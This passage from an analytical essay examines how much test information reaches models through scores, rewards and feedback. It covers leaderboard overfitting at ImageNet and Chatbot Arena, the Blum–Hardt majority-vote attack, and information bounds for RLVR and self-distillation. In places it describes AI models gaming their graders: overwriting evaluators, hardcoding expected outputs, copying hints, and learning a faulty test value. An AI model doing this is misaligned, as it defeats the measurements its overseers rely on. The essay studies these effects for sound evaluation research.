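It is hard to know how much the extra submissions helped. According to AIwire, Google had reached an error rate of 4.8% in February 2015, and Baidu reported 4.58% in May. The test had 100,000 images. At that size, an error rate near 4.6% has a standard error of about 0.07 percentage points. If a team tested 200 unrelated programs of equal quality, the best-scoring one would look about 0.18 points better than it really was, which is close to Baidu's lead of 0.22 points. But variants of one system make most of the same mistakes, so picking the best score would have gained Baidu less.

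The scores influenced Baidu's program much as rewards influence a model in RLVR. Engineers kept what scored well, and the program never received a test label as input. If RLVR is legitimate because a model never sees its reward, then Baidu's team did nothing wrong either. But the team could not claim that its use of the scores was authorized, because the organizers had agreed to only two scores a week.

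### Building a high score from random guesses

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how much someone who knows nothing about a task can gain from scores alone. They studied contests like those on the website Kaggle, where a public leaderboard shows scores on some of the hidden labels and the organizers use the rest to choose a winner. Suppose each label is 0 or 1, and 4,000 of them count toward the public score. An attacker with 400 submissions could proceed as follows:

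1. Submit 400 random lists of labels.
2. Keep the lists that get at least half of the public labels right.
3. For each label, take a majority vote among the kept lists, and submit the result.

A random list gets half the labels right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√4,000, or about 0.79 percentage points. The attacker keeps about 200 lists. The average of the upper half of a bell curve is about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the kept lists get about 50.63% of the public labels right on average.

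On average, then, about 101.26 of the 200 votes on any one public label are right, with a standard deviation of about 7.07. That is 1.26 votes, or 0.18 standard deviations, above a tie, so the majority is right about 57.1% of the time. The final list therefore has 2,283 correct public labels instead of 2,000. On all other labels it is right only half the time, because nothing in the procedure depended on them.

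Blum and Hardt ran the attack with 4,000 public labels and 8,000 others. The public score rose well above chance, while accuracy on the other labels stayed near 50%. Kaggle's rounding of scores to five decimal places did not protect against the attack, which still works when scores are off by up to 1/√n, or about 1.6 percentage points here. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) describes a stronger version that reverses every label in a low-scoring list instead of discarding the list. In the example, this doubles the number of votes and raises the public score to about 60%.

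The best single list out of 400 would score only about 52.3%. In general, the advantage from picking the best of k submissions on n labels grows like √(log k / n), while the advantage from combining them grows like √(k / n). This helps explain why the ImageNet organizers worried about more than a team picking the best of many finished programs. A team that lets scores guide its research can accumulate many small lucky gains instead of benefiting from one lucky score.

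The attack also weakens the claim that selection can't carry test content. The attacker never reads a label and learns only whether each list got at least half right, yet the final list beats chance on the public labels. That advantage can only have come from the labels, so the list contains information about the answers, unlike GenProg's deletions, which fitted their tests without containing anything from them.

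ImageNet is a harder target because it has 1,000 categories instead of two. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that, for an attacker who starts with no knowledge of the labels, the number of queries needed for a given advantage grows at least in proportion to the number of categories. An attacker with a good model can do better by considering only the model's two most likely categories for each image, but their best attack on 50,000 ImageNet images gained only about 3 points with 5,000 queries. They also point out that researchers had reported hundreds of results on the same ImageNet test images, and that the best models still did well on newly collected ones. Baidu's 200 submissions are therefore unlikely to have produced a large false gain, but they mattered because fractions of a point separated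 the leading teams.

### Answers that give away less

Researchers can also inflate a score without meaning to. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst who wants to predict a label from 10,000 attributes. The labels were random, so no method could be right more than 50% of the time on new data. The analyst had 10,000 examples for training and another 10,000 reserved for checking results, called a holdout set.

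The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into one classifier. It scored over 63% on both sets. The holdout set did not reveal the overfitting because the analyst had already used it to choose the attributes. Dwork and colleagues call this adaptive data analysis, in which each step depends on earlier results from the same data.

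They propose Thresholdout, a method that answers the analyst's questions without giving direct access to the holdout set. It compares each question's answer on the training set with its answer on the holdout set. If the two are close, it returns the training answer, so the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added and deducts one from a preset budget, and it stops answering when the budget reaches zero. The number of questions it can handle grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided that relatively few of them expose overfitting. In the simulation, Thresholdout kept the classifier from overfitting to the holdout set.

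Blum and Hardt's Ladder applies a similar idea to leaderboards. It shows a team a new score only if that score beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With k submissions and n test examples, the largest possible error grows like the cube root of log(k)/n. Doubling submissions from 400 to 800 raises this quantity by about 4%, compared with 41% for √(k/n).

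However, the protection depends on limiting the number of accounts. Zheng proved a version of the bound that also grows with the cube root of that number, so 30 accounts would make it about three times as loose. With a new account for every submission, the Ladder reveals as much as an ordinary leaderboard. The accounts Baidu's team created would therefore have weakened even this defense.

Ordinary contestants may do little harm. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest about photo quality, the ranking barely changed because the contestants had hardly overfitted to the public labels. Blum and Hardt suggest that this can happen when people use a leaderboard only to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best, since they are then in effect following the Ladder's rule voluntarily.

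Dwork and colleagues use max-information to measure how much a set of answers reveals about the test set. Each test set that the organizers could have drawn has some probability, and learning scores makes some of these test sets more likely and others less. If no test set can become more than 2^k times as likely as before, the max-information is at most k bits. The limits for successive answers add up, and if the total is k bits, any misleading result that would have probability β on a fresh test set has probability at most 2^k × β on the reused one. An average measure of information would not support this guarantee, since a low average can hide a rare but severe leak.

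The simplest case is one where k bits are enough to write down all the earlier answers. The probability that the next classifier's score on n labels is more than ε too high is then at most

$$2^k e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

With 4,000 labels and no earlier answers, the probability of a score five points too high is at most e^(−20), or about two in a billion. After 20 yes-or-no answers the bound is 0.2%, and after 29 it exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. This worst-case bound is very cautious. The boosting attack needs about 200 submissions to gain five points on the same labels.

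Processing the answers afterward can't increase their max-information, whether an engineer studies the scores or an algorithm turns them into weight updates. A model never sees its reward, which may matter for judging its conduct but doesn't preserve the tests as an independent measure.

### A budget that depends on the claim

These results suggest another possible rule, under which feedback from a test is legitimate up to a budget. The size of that budget would depend on what someone later uses the score to claim. Reading a file of expected outputs would use up the whole budget at once, while receiving a score would use a little of it. Within-episode access and selection across episodes would then differ in degree, at least in their effect on measurement.

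Under the formula, the budget depends strongly on how precise the claim is. With the same 4,000 labels, the guarantee against a ten-point error lasts for 115 yes-or-no answers, but the guarantee against a two-point error lasts for only five. Similarly, 200 submissions would hardly undermine the claim that Baidu's program recognizes most photographs, but they are a much bigger problem for the claim that it beats Google's by 0.22 points.

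ImageNet's limit was a crude version of such a budget, since it restricted the rate of submissions and not the total. A patient team could have made 200 submissions within the rules in just under two years and learned just as much. The limit was therefore partly about fairness. If every team gets scores at the same rate, their results remain roughly comparable even if all are slightly too high. This fits the organizers' statement that Baidu's results might not be "directly comparable" to those of other teams, a milder charge than calling them false.

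In RLVR, the tests exist to score the model repeatedly. A developer has no reason to limit a model to two episodes a week if nobody will use the training reward as the final measure of its ability. The leaky reward in Zhang's experiment was a misleading measure, but the held-out tests still gave a fair comparison because they were not used in training.

The budget applies to those held-out tests. A developer who checks them after every training run and keeps the best model uses it up as Baidu's engineers did, and training on the benchmark questions themselves would use up far more. GenProg's users had no separate measure.

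The budget view has two weaknesses as a general criterion. Its formula assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases that matter, but programmers choose unit tests by hand, so developers can't use it to calculate how many times they may safely run a particular suite. The view also doesn't cover tampering, since an agent can overwrite its evaluator without using any of the budget.

### Private versions on a public leaderboard

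A similar dispute broke out in 2025 over Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses these votes to rate each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few developers were testing many private versions of their models and publishing only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to the Llama 4 release.

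To find out how much luck could affect a rating, Singh and colleagues entered two copies of the same model. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena, which runs the site, replied that the two margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who picks the best of many results is exploiting that noise. With a margin of error of roughly 20 points on each rating, the best of 27 identical models would be rated about 20 points too high on average.

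Arena estimated the bias at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes arrive. It also objected that Singh and colleagues had arbitrarily chosen the spread between versions in a simulation where private testing raised a rating by about 100 points. This criticism is fair, since they give a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

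Both sides had something at stake. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard. Arena sells evaluations to developers, and that business had annualized revenue of $100 million by June 2026, according to Constantin (2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*).

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private result and to cap the number of private versions, for example at three at a time. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated on April 30, includes neither measure. Any developer may test multiple private versions, as capacity allows, and Arena shares the results only with that developer. If the developer releases one of the models, Arena marks its rating as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after the release.

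So the norm at Arena is now close to the opposite of ImageNet's. Developers can get a great deal of feedback, but a public rating isn't settled until fresh data comes in. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) is stricter about contests, recommending that organizers judge contestants only on examples that never contributed to a reported score. Arena does not promise to discard the earlier votes, so some of the bias could remain until new votes outnumber them.

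Fresh votes also can't correct for a model that suits Arena's voters unusually well, because new voters with the same tastes will probably like its style too. Meta's experimental Llama 4 entry was a version customized "to optimize for human preference", according to an Arena statement that Willison (2025) quotes. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built to resemble Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so the result may not carry over to real voters.

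Even if it doesn't, fresh data from the same source can remove only the effect of luck. Similarly, a new test suite would not expose a coding model that skips commonly untested cases if the suite also leaves those cases out.

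## How much test information a reward can carry: a model trained by changing 13 numbers

Blum and Hardt's attacker extracted hidden labels from a few hundred scores. A policy in RLVR gets a score for every attempt, and a large training run can include millions of attempts, so the reply that the signal carries too little information needs a quantitative check. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) approached the question by severely limiting how much a model could keep from its training and measuring how much it still improved.

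### Thirteen dials

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. A cheaper method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix and learns a small correction to it. Even the smallest LoRA correction for a model with eight billion weights has about three million trainable numbers. Morris and colleagues, who work at Meta, Cornell and Carnegie Mellon, devised a far smaller version called TinyLoRA, which adds the following correction to a weight matrix W:

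$$\Delta W = U\,\Sigma\,M\,V^{T}, \qquad M = v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \dots + v_uP_u$$

U, Σ and V come from W and describe the few directions in which it acts most strongly. Each P_i is a small random matrix that stays fixed during training. Training changes only the numbers v_1 to v_u, which many weight matrices can share. Changing one of these numbers moves a huge number of weights at once, in a direction that training can't alter.

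Morris and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model, on the roughly 7,500 training problems in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. An attempt earned reward if its final answer exactly matched the reference answer, so the reference answers did the job that tests do in programming. For comparison, they also trained the model by supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to predict written solutions word by word. These are its scores on separate GSM8K problems:

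| Trainable numbers | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Reinforcement learning raised the score by about four points with only one trainable number, while supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million.

The jump from 76% to 91% probably overstates what the model learned. When Morris and colleagues trained the same model on harder problems, again changing 13 numbers, its GSM8K score went from 88.2% to 91.8%. They took that higher starting score from another group's evaluation. The untrained model was the same, so the 12-point difference between the starting scores must come from how each group ran the benchmark, perhaps from the prompt or the required answer format. The gain on MATH-500, a harder benchmark, is more convincing. Changing 13 numbers raised that score from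 64.6% to 74.6%, while full fine-tuning reached 78.2%.

The result also depends on the model. Llama barely improved with fewer than five trainable numbers and needed about 500 to reach 85% on GSM8K.

### What 208 bits can hold

The update is too small for the model to have improved by storing the answers. Each of the 13 numbers takes 16 bits, so the whole update fits in 208 bits (26 bytes), or about 0.03 bits per training problem. A decimal digit takes 3.3 bits, so the update could record at most 62 one-digit answers, even without recording which problems they belonged to. Morris and colleagues also tried seven learning rates and reported the best, but that choice adds less than three bits.

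The small size also limits overfitting. 208 bits allow only 2^208 possible trained models, so the formula that bounded errors on a reused leaderboard applies here with k = 208. If the training problems are a random sample, the probability that the final model scores more than ten points better on them than on new problems is at most 2^208 × e^(−150), or about 0.3%.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) develops this kind of argument into accuracy guarantees for four types of task, including programming. It combines TinyLoRA with other ways of compressing the update. The guaranteed accuracies were within 6–11% of what the trained models achieved, and the compressed models kept 84–97% of the performance of ordinary LoRA.

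However, the rewards carried more information than the 13 numbers could store. The model attempted each problem four times in each of three passes through the data, which gives about 90,000 verdicts, or up to 12 bits per problem. A model with billions of trainable weights could store all of it. The experiment shows that a model can improve a great deal without storing answers, but it does not show that models in ordinary training store none.

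### One bit per episode

In *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, John Schulman argues that a model of any size learns on the order of one bit per episode from policy-gradient training. He starts from the update for one episode, G = S × A, where S is the gradient of the log-probability of everything the model wrote and A is the advantage.

Now let R be the reward function, which depends on hidden tests. Given the current weights and the training history, S reveals nothing new about R, because the model wrote its attempt without any further information about the tests. Only A depends on them. Multiplying a single number by a long list of other numbers can't create information about the tests, so the update can contain no more than the advantage does:

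$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \;\le\; I(A; R \mid S, \text{history}) \;\le\; H(A)$$

Here I is the information that one quantity gives about another, and H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to record an outcome. For a pass-or-fail reward with a fixed baseline and a pass rate of p, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass-or-fail verdict carries exactly one bit of information when the pass rate is 50%. At a pass rate of 1%, it carries on average 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits, because the verdict is almost always the same. In GRPO, the advantage depends on a whole group of attempts, but eight verdicts still carry at most eight bits in total.

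The derivation doesn't hold if the model can read the tests. Its attempt may then contain expected outputs, so S itself carries information about the tests, and an update that reinforces the attempt can put thousands of bits of test content into the weights. The one-bit limit therefore applies to selection across episodes only when the model can't read the tests during an episode. The distinction between reading a test and being selected by it thus has a mathematical basis that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

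If reinforcement learning supplies so little information, a small correction should be able to hold all of it. Thinking Machines tested this. One run used about 10,000 math problems with 32 attempts at each, which could supply at most 320,000 bits. The smallest LoRA correction, with three million numbers, matched full fine-tuning. This agrees with the bound but doesn't confirm the exact figure, since three million numbers could also hold a signal several times larger.

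Rare passes carry more information than common ones. At a pass rate of 1%, a pass carries log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, while a failure carries only 0.0145 bits. One bit is therefore a limit on the average verdict rather than on every verdict. But the model needs about 100 attempts to get that pass, so the average is still 0.08 bits per attempt. The difference matters most for a rare hack, because a model can learn much more from one lucky attempt than from an average one. This is consistent with the large advantage that GRPO gives to a single passing attempt in a failing group.

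Others object that the reward sets the limit, not reinforcement learning itself. A grader that reports how many of 100 tests passed can return 101 different scores, which allows up to 6.7 bits per episode. A grader that scores every step could supply information in proportion to the attempt's length. Schulman accepts a version of this point, noting that the estimate may apply only to policy-gradient methods. An algorithm that also trained the model to predict what it observes could learn much more from each episode.

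### Why so few bits are enough

Reinforcement learning can produce large gains within a few dozen steps, even though it gets very little information per token (a word or part of a word). Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that one token of pretraining text provides up to 16 bits early on, and a few bits once the model predicts text well. In reinforcement learning, an attempt at a hard problem may run to tens of thousands of tokens and provide one bit at the end.

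A plausible explanation is that the few bits in a reward are about whether the answer is correct, while most of what a model learns from predicting a written solution concerns the writer's phrasing and other details that don't affect correctness. Over many attempts, the features that help the model succeed keep earning reward, and the effects of irrelevant ones mostly cancel out. The reward also only has to supply the difference between what the model does now and what it needs to do. A few hundred bits can't teach a model English or arithmetic, but they may be enough to make it more reliable at using arithmetic it already knows.

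Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs for GSM8K and that training changes only its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. Their comparison with supervised fine-tuning only partly supports this, because the supervised model learned from solutions it had not written. They note that training on a model's own outputs might work differently.

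This explanation assumes that the reward measures what the developer wants. If a grader accepts hacks, the bits in its reward are just as well targeted, but at passing the tests rather than at what the developer wants. The same efficiency would then let a model learn to cheat from very little feedback.

### Memorizing answers or choosing a strategy

The reply about quantity is largely right about memorization, because rewards pass on an answer very slowly unless the model can already produce it fairly often. Suppose an answer is a whole number below 1,000 and the model can only guess. Recording the answer takes about ten bits. A blind guess passes only once in 1,000 tries, so each verdict carries about 0.011 bits, and 32 attempts together supply less than half a bit, out of a possible 32.

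A model can still memorize a label from pass-or-fail rewards alone, though slowly, as a small experiment in *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* showed. The number of episodes it needed grew almost in proportion to the number of possible labels, while supervised learning took two episodes.

Information from many visits to a task with short outputs could therefore accumulate. In the version of `digit_sum` whose third test wrongly expects 5 for the input 123, the expected value is a single digit, so there are only ten to try. If a model happened to write code that treated 123 as a special case, and varied the digit it returned, it would find the accepted value within about ten attempts, and further training could make that answer permanent. The model would have learned part of the answer key without seeing it. The main obstacle is that little would lead a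 model to write such code.

Choosing a strategy takes much less information than memorizing a set of answers. Before training, Qwen3-4B overwrote or tried to overwrite its evaluator in 0.09% of responses. Selecting a behavior that rare takes about log₂(1/0.0009), or ten bits, so even a 208-bit update could encode about 20 such choices. Selecting a behavior the model already shows half the time takes only one bit. Training will need more episodes than these bit counts imply, since gradient updates don't use information perfectly.

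*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed how quickly a reward can make a model almost always do something it already did often. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, wrote Python code in 65% of its answers to MATH-500 problems, although it could not run the code. Shao and colleagues rewarded it for any response containing the word "python", whether or not the answer was correct. After 20 training steps, it wrote code more than 99% of the time.

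Writing code happened to be a good strategy for this model. Before training, its answers were correct 60.9% of the time when they contained code and 35.0% when they didn't. Making it begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by more than 21 points. Training on a single math problem with its correct answer also raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 26 points. One answer can't contain the solutions to hundreds of other problems, so the reward must have changed how the model approached them.

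A habit of cheating could spread through the weights in the same way. The reward doesn't need to carry any of the tests' contents if the model can get them elsewhere. A few bits of reward can teach it to open the test file, where it can then read every expected output in every later episode. The models that learned to copy hints from their prompts needed the reward only to make them prefer copying.

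So a limit on information prevents a model from memorizing thousands of answers, but it hardly restricts which strategy the model adopts. A developer can't rely on a one-bit reward to prevent hardcoding. It matters more whether the model tends to hardcode, whether it can see anything worth copying, and whether the tests reward it for copying.

### Gains from random rewards

Some of the improvement from RLVR may require no information from the tests. Shao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, giving each attempt a reward with a probability of one half regardless of its content. The model's MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Rewarding only answers that matched a chosen incorrect label raised the score by 24.1 points.

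This did not hold for most other models. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also improved with random rewards, but more slowly, while Llama 3 and OLMo-2 models stayed about the same or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) replicates this contrast with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. A version of the Qwen model that had already been trained further gained little. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), rewards unrelated to correctness helped a Llama model, but only on two kinds of logic task.

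Researchers disagree about why random rewards help. On average, such rewards favor no answer over any other, so their effects should cancel out. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to GRPO's limit on how far an update can move the policy. Suppose an update can change a token's probability by at most 20% of its current value. A token with a probability of 2% hits the limit at 2.4%, but one with a probability of 90% can rise to 100% without reaching it. The limit therefore holds back increases in rare behavior more than in common behavior, which would strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the share of answers with code rose to as much as 95.6% under random rewards. Without the limit, results varied widely from run to run.

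*Reasoning or Memorization?* instead points to contamination, since the Qwen models may have seen the benchmark problems before. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both accounts and argues that random rewards help stronger models because most of their answers are right, so fewer wrong answers are reinforced. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open and note that the studies used different prompts, models and limits on the update.

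More recent experiments make it unlikely that contamination explains everything. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated new arithmetic problems and used them to train versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different stages of its original training. For a version from the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by only 4.3. A slightly later version, from a stage with more carefully selected data, gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards. Accuracy rose from 13.5% to between 59.0% and 77.5% in four of its eight runs.

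That version gained the most of the 12 that Mao and colleagues tested from the later stage. The average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and only three versions had average gains above ten points. They also found larger gains from random rewards at later stages on MBPP programming problems, so the effect is not confined to mathematics.

Another experiment replaced the text of each training question with random tokens. The accuracy of one version of the model still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The instruction seems to have been enough to bring out useful behavior, which the random rewards then sometimes reinforced.

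Mao and colleagues also prove that random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. If two training runs use the same random draws but different answer keys, the model writes the same attempts in both, receives the same rewards and ends with the same weights, so the answer key can't have influenced it. The proof assumes that nobody uses the answers to decide when to stop training or which run to keep. If a developer trained eight models on random rewards and kept the one with the best test score, that choice would give the final model up to three bits of test information. The average gain of 26.8 points doesn't depend on choosing among runs.

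The argument that RLVR taints everything a model writes assumes that different tests would have produced different weights. This assumption is false when the rewards are random, even if the model's score rises by 20 points. It is true of ordinary RLVR, but some of the improvement may come from habits that training would have strengthened anyway. It is hard to say how much. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones, but it would be a mistake to attribute 21.4 of the 29.1 points to those habits. With correct rewards, the model's use of code rose at first and then gradually fell as it got better at reasoning in plain language, so it was learning something that random rewards had not taught it.

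## Failed tests shown to a teacher copy and trained into the weights

A failed test usually produces more information than RLVR uses. The grader may print the input, the program's output and the expected output, but the update uses only a reward of zero. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), which uses the rest of that information. A copy of the model reads the failed tests, and training moves the model toward what the copy would have written. SDPO resembles an agent opening a test file, because the copy reads test contents, but it also resembles learning from reward, because those contents can affect later answers only through the weights.

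### From a failed test to a weight update

Hübotter and colleagues call the copy the teacher and the model that attempts the task the student. On programming problems, one training step works as follows:

1. The student reads a problem and writes eight attempts.
2. The grader runs each attempt and returns feedback. For a wrong answer, this lists the failing input, the program's output and the expected output. For a crash, it gives the error message and the last input.
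3. The training code writes a longer prompt for the teacher. If one of the eight attempts passed, the prompt includes it as a correct solution. If none passed, the prompt includes the feedback on the failed attempt.
4. The teacher doesn't write a new answer. It goes through the student's attempt and, at each position, gives its own probabilities for the next token.
5. The update moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

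Test text first appears in the teacher's prompt at step 3. It is no longer visible after step 5, because the student's next prompt again contains only the problem.

The loss for one attempt adds up the disagreement at every position:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \mathrm{stopgrad}[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})]\big)$$

Here x is the problem, f is whatever else the teacher receives, and y_{<t} is the part of the attempt before position t. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. The stopgrad operator makes the update treat the teacher's probabilities as fixed. Without it, the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback. In the programming experiments, the teacher's weights lag behind the student's, moving 1% of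 the way toward them at each step.

Reducing this loss is equivalent to a policy-gradient update in which every possible token v has its own advantage:

$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose the student writes the usual loop for `digit_sum` but starts it with `while n > 9` instead of `while n > 0`. The loop stops before adding the first digit, so the function returns 5 for the input 123, and the feedback lists the expected output as 6. After `n >`, the student assigned probability 0.6 to `9` and 0.4 to `0`. With the feedback in its context, the teacher assigns 0.1 and 0.9. The advantage is then ln(0.1/0.6) ≈ −1.79 for `9` and ln(0.9/0.4) ≈ +0.81 for `0`, and this position adds about 0.75 to the loss. The advantage is zero wherever the teacher and student assign the same probability. GRPO would give every token in the attempt the same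 advantage, which would be zero if all eight attempts failed.

This is the correction a programmer would make after reading the same failed test. The faulty test that expects 5 for 123 could lead to a worse result. After reading that a correct loop had failed this test, the teacher might give more probability to opening the function with `if n == 123`. One update couldn't teach the student the whole special case, because the teacher only scores text the student has already written. But it could make the student more likely to write `if`, and in later attempts that began this way, the teacher could give more probability to 123 and eventually 5. The student would then have learned a number that was in the test file but never in its prompt. This case is hypothetical, though Hübotter and colleagues warn that a model may fail to learn from misleading feedback.

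The limit of about one bit per episode doesn't apply here, because it depends on the tests affecting the update only through a single score. In the programming experiments, SDPO compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for the student's 20 most likely tokens at each position, plus the combined probability of all other tokens. An attempt of 1,000 tokens therefore has 21,000 advantages, and the feedback can influence all of them.

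### Better at the training problems

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 LiveCodeBench problems published between February and May 2025. They divided the tests as programming contests do, using public tests for feedback during training and private tests for validation. But the public tests were a random half of the private ones, and training and validation used the same problems.

Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of the problems before training. After 80 steps, it solved 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO, a difference of about ten problems. SDPO also reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) later reported a similar lead for SDPO on one measure (0.467 to 0.411) but almost none on another (0.643 to 0.639).

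The test output contributed to the gain. When the teacher received only the output from failed attempts, the student reached 39.9% after 60 steps. The student reached 42.6% when the teacher received only correct solutions from the student's own attempts, and 48.3% when the teacher received both.

These scores can't distinguish better programming from better knowledge of the 131 problems. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* They trained on half of the problems, using only some of each problem's tests, and kept the other half of the problems for evaluation. The table gives the change in percentage points after 200 steps, averaged over four seeds:

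| Method and evaluation | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDPO, training problems, tests used in training | +23.1 | +22.5 | +18.3 |
| SDPO, training problems, held-out tests | +18.4 | +17.2 | +16.7 |
| SDPO, new problems | −2.5 | −0.5 | −9.9 |
| GRPO, new problems | +3.7 | +4.9 | +2.6 |

Between 76% and 91% of SDPO's gain remained on the held-out tests. The gain would have vanished if SDPO had mainly taught the models a list of expected outputs, so they had mostly learned programs that solve the training problems. Yet they got no better at solving new problems. The reply that reward instills general methods and not particular answers doesn't account for this outcome, because a model can learn a program that handles every input to one problem without learning to solve others.

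Whether SDPO beat GRPO also depended on how long training ran. On the two Qwen models, GRPO overtook SDPO after about 160 steps, even on the training problems.

The test text may not have caused the learning to be so narrow. Adhinarta and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on science questions and tool use, where the teacher received correct solutions and no test output. In four of the five subjects, SDPO training lowered average accuracy on the others. For example, SDPO training on chemistry lowered it by 16.6 points, while GRPO training raised it by 1.6. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, attributes such harm to the kind of information the teacher receives and classes error feedback as only partial information. Complete solutions could be the common cause, since the teacher often had one in the programming experiments too.

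### When feedback added nothing

In one experiment, giving the teacher feedback didn't help. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (Barnes, 2026) applied SDPO to five tasks from KernelBench, where a model writes code for graphics processors. An attempt succeeded if it was correct and ran faster than the reference version. The success rate averaged 26.3% when the teacher received feedback on compilation, correctness, speed and errors, and 30.4% when it received none. The rate was three to five percentage points higher without feedback for all three random seeds.

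Barnes suggests that speed measurements already provide a detailed training signal, or that a model with 120 billion parameters has already learned what an error message would add. The experiment is weak evidence for either explanation. Both versions did worse than the model did before this training, when it succeeded in 39.8% of samples. The training was also very short, and the feedback did not list expected outputs as the LiveCodeBench feedback did.

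Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, a February paper on written critiques. Their tasks were reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. They wanted the critiques to improve a model's first answer, even though users would not supply critiques. Ordinary reinforcement learning on whole conversations made the model better at revising its work after a critique but hardly improved its first answers.

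One of their two methods trains on the revision:

1. The model answers the original prompt x₀, and a judge writes a critique.
2. The model reads the critique and writes a second answer, y₁.
3. The update changes the probability of writing y₁ in response to x₀ alone, as if the critique had never existed.

The size and direction of the update depend on the advantage, which is the revision's reward minus the average reward of the first answers. If two of eight first answers are correct and all eight revisions are correct, each revision has an advantage of 0.75, but it would be zero if the revisions were compared with one another.

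In SDPO, the student writes its attempt before any feedback exists, and the teacher only adjusts the probabilities. Here the model writes its second answer with the critique in context, so it can repeat parts of the critique, and training then reinforces those words without the critique in context.

The second method trains the model to predict the critique itself. Both methods beat GRPO on first answers. If someone used failed tests as critiques, which Song and colleagues did not do, the second method would teach a model to write out test results, and it would be hard to deny that the model had learned the tests.

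### Did the model see the tests?

Whether an SDPO model has seen its tests depends on what counts as the model. *A Brief Overview* (Cui, Li and Li, 2026) calls the student's behavior "blind" and the teacher's "informed", but the two roles share the same weights, apart from a small lag between teacher and student. If the model is a set of weights, nearly the same weights processed the test text, but if it is the policy working on a task, its inputs included no tests.

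The reply that a model never sees its reward doesn't settle this case. In the earlier notation, the tests don't enter through s_t, the student's input, which supports the reply. But R(τ) isn't the only way they enter, because the advantages come from a second pass over the attempt with the tests in context.

Another experiment by Hübotter and colleagues weakens the claim that the student saw nothing. They gave Qwen3-8B feedback in two ways on LiveCodeBench problems it could rarely solve. One kept feedback from earlier attempts in the prompt while the model tried again. The other, SDPO, used the feedback to update the weights, and each new attempt began from the problem alone. On the nine hardest problems, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts 53.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling without feedback and 35.6% for keeping feedback in the prompt.

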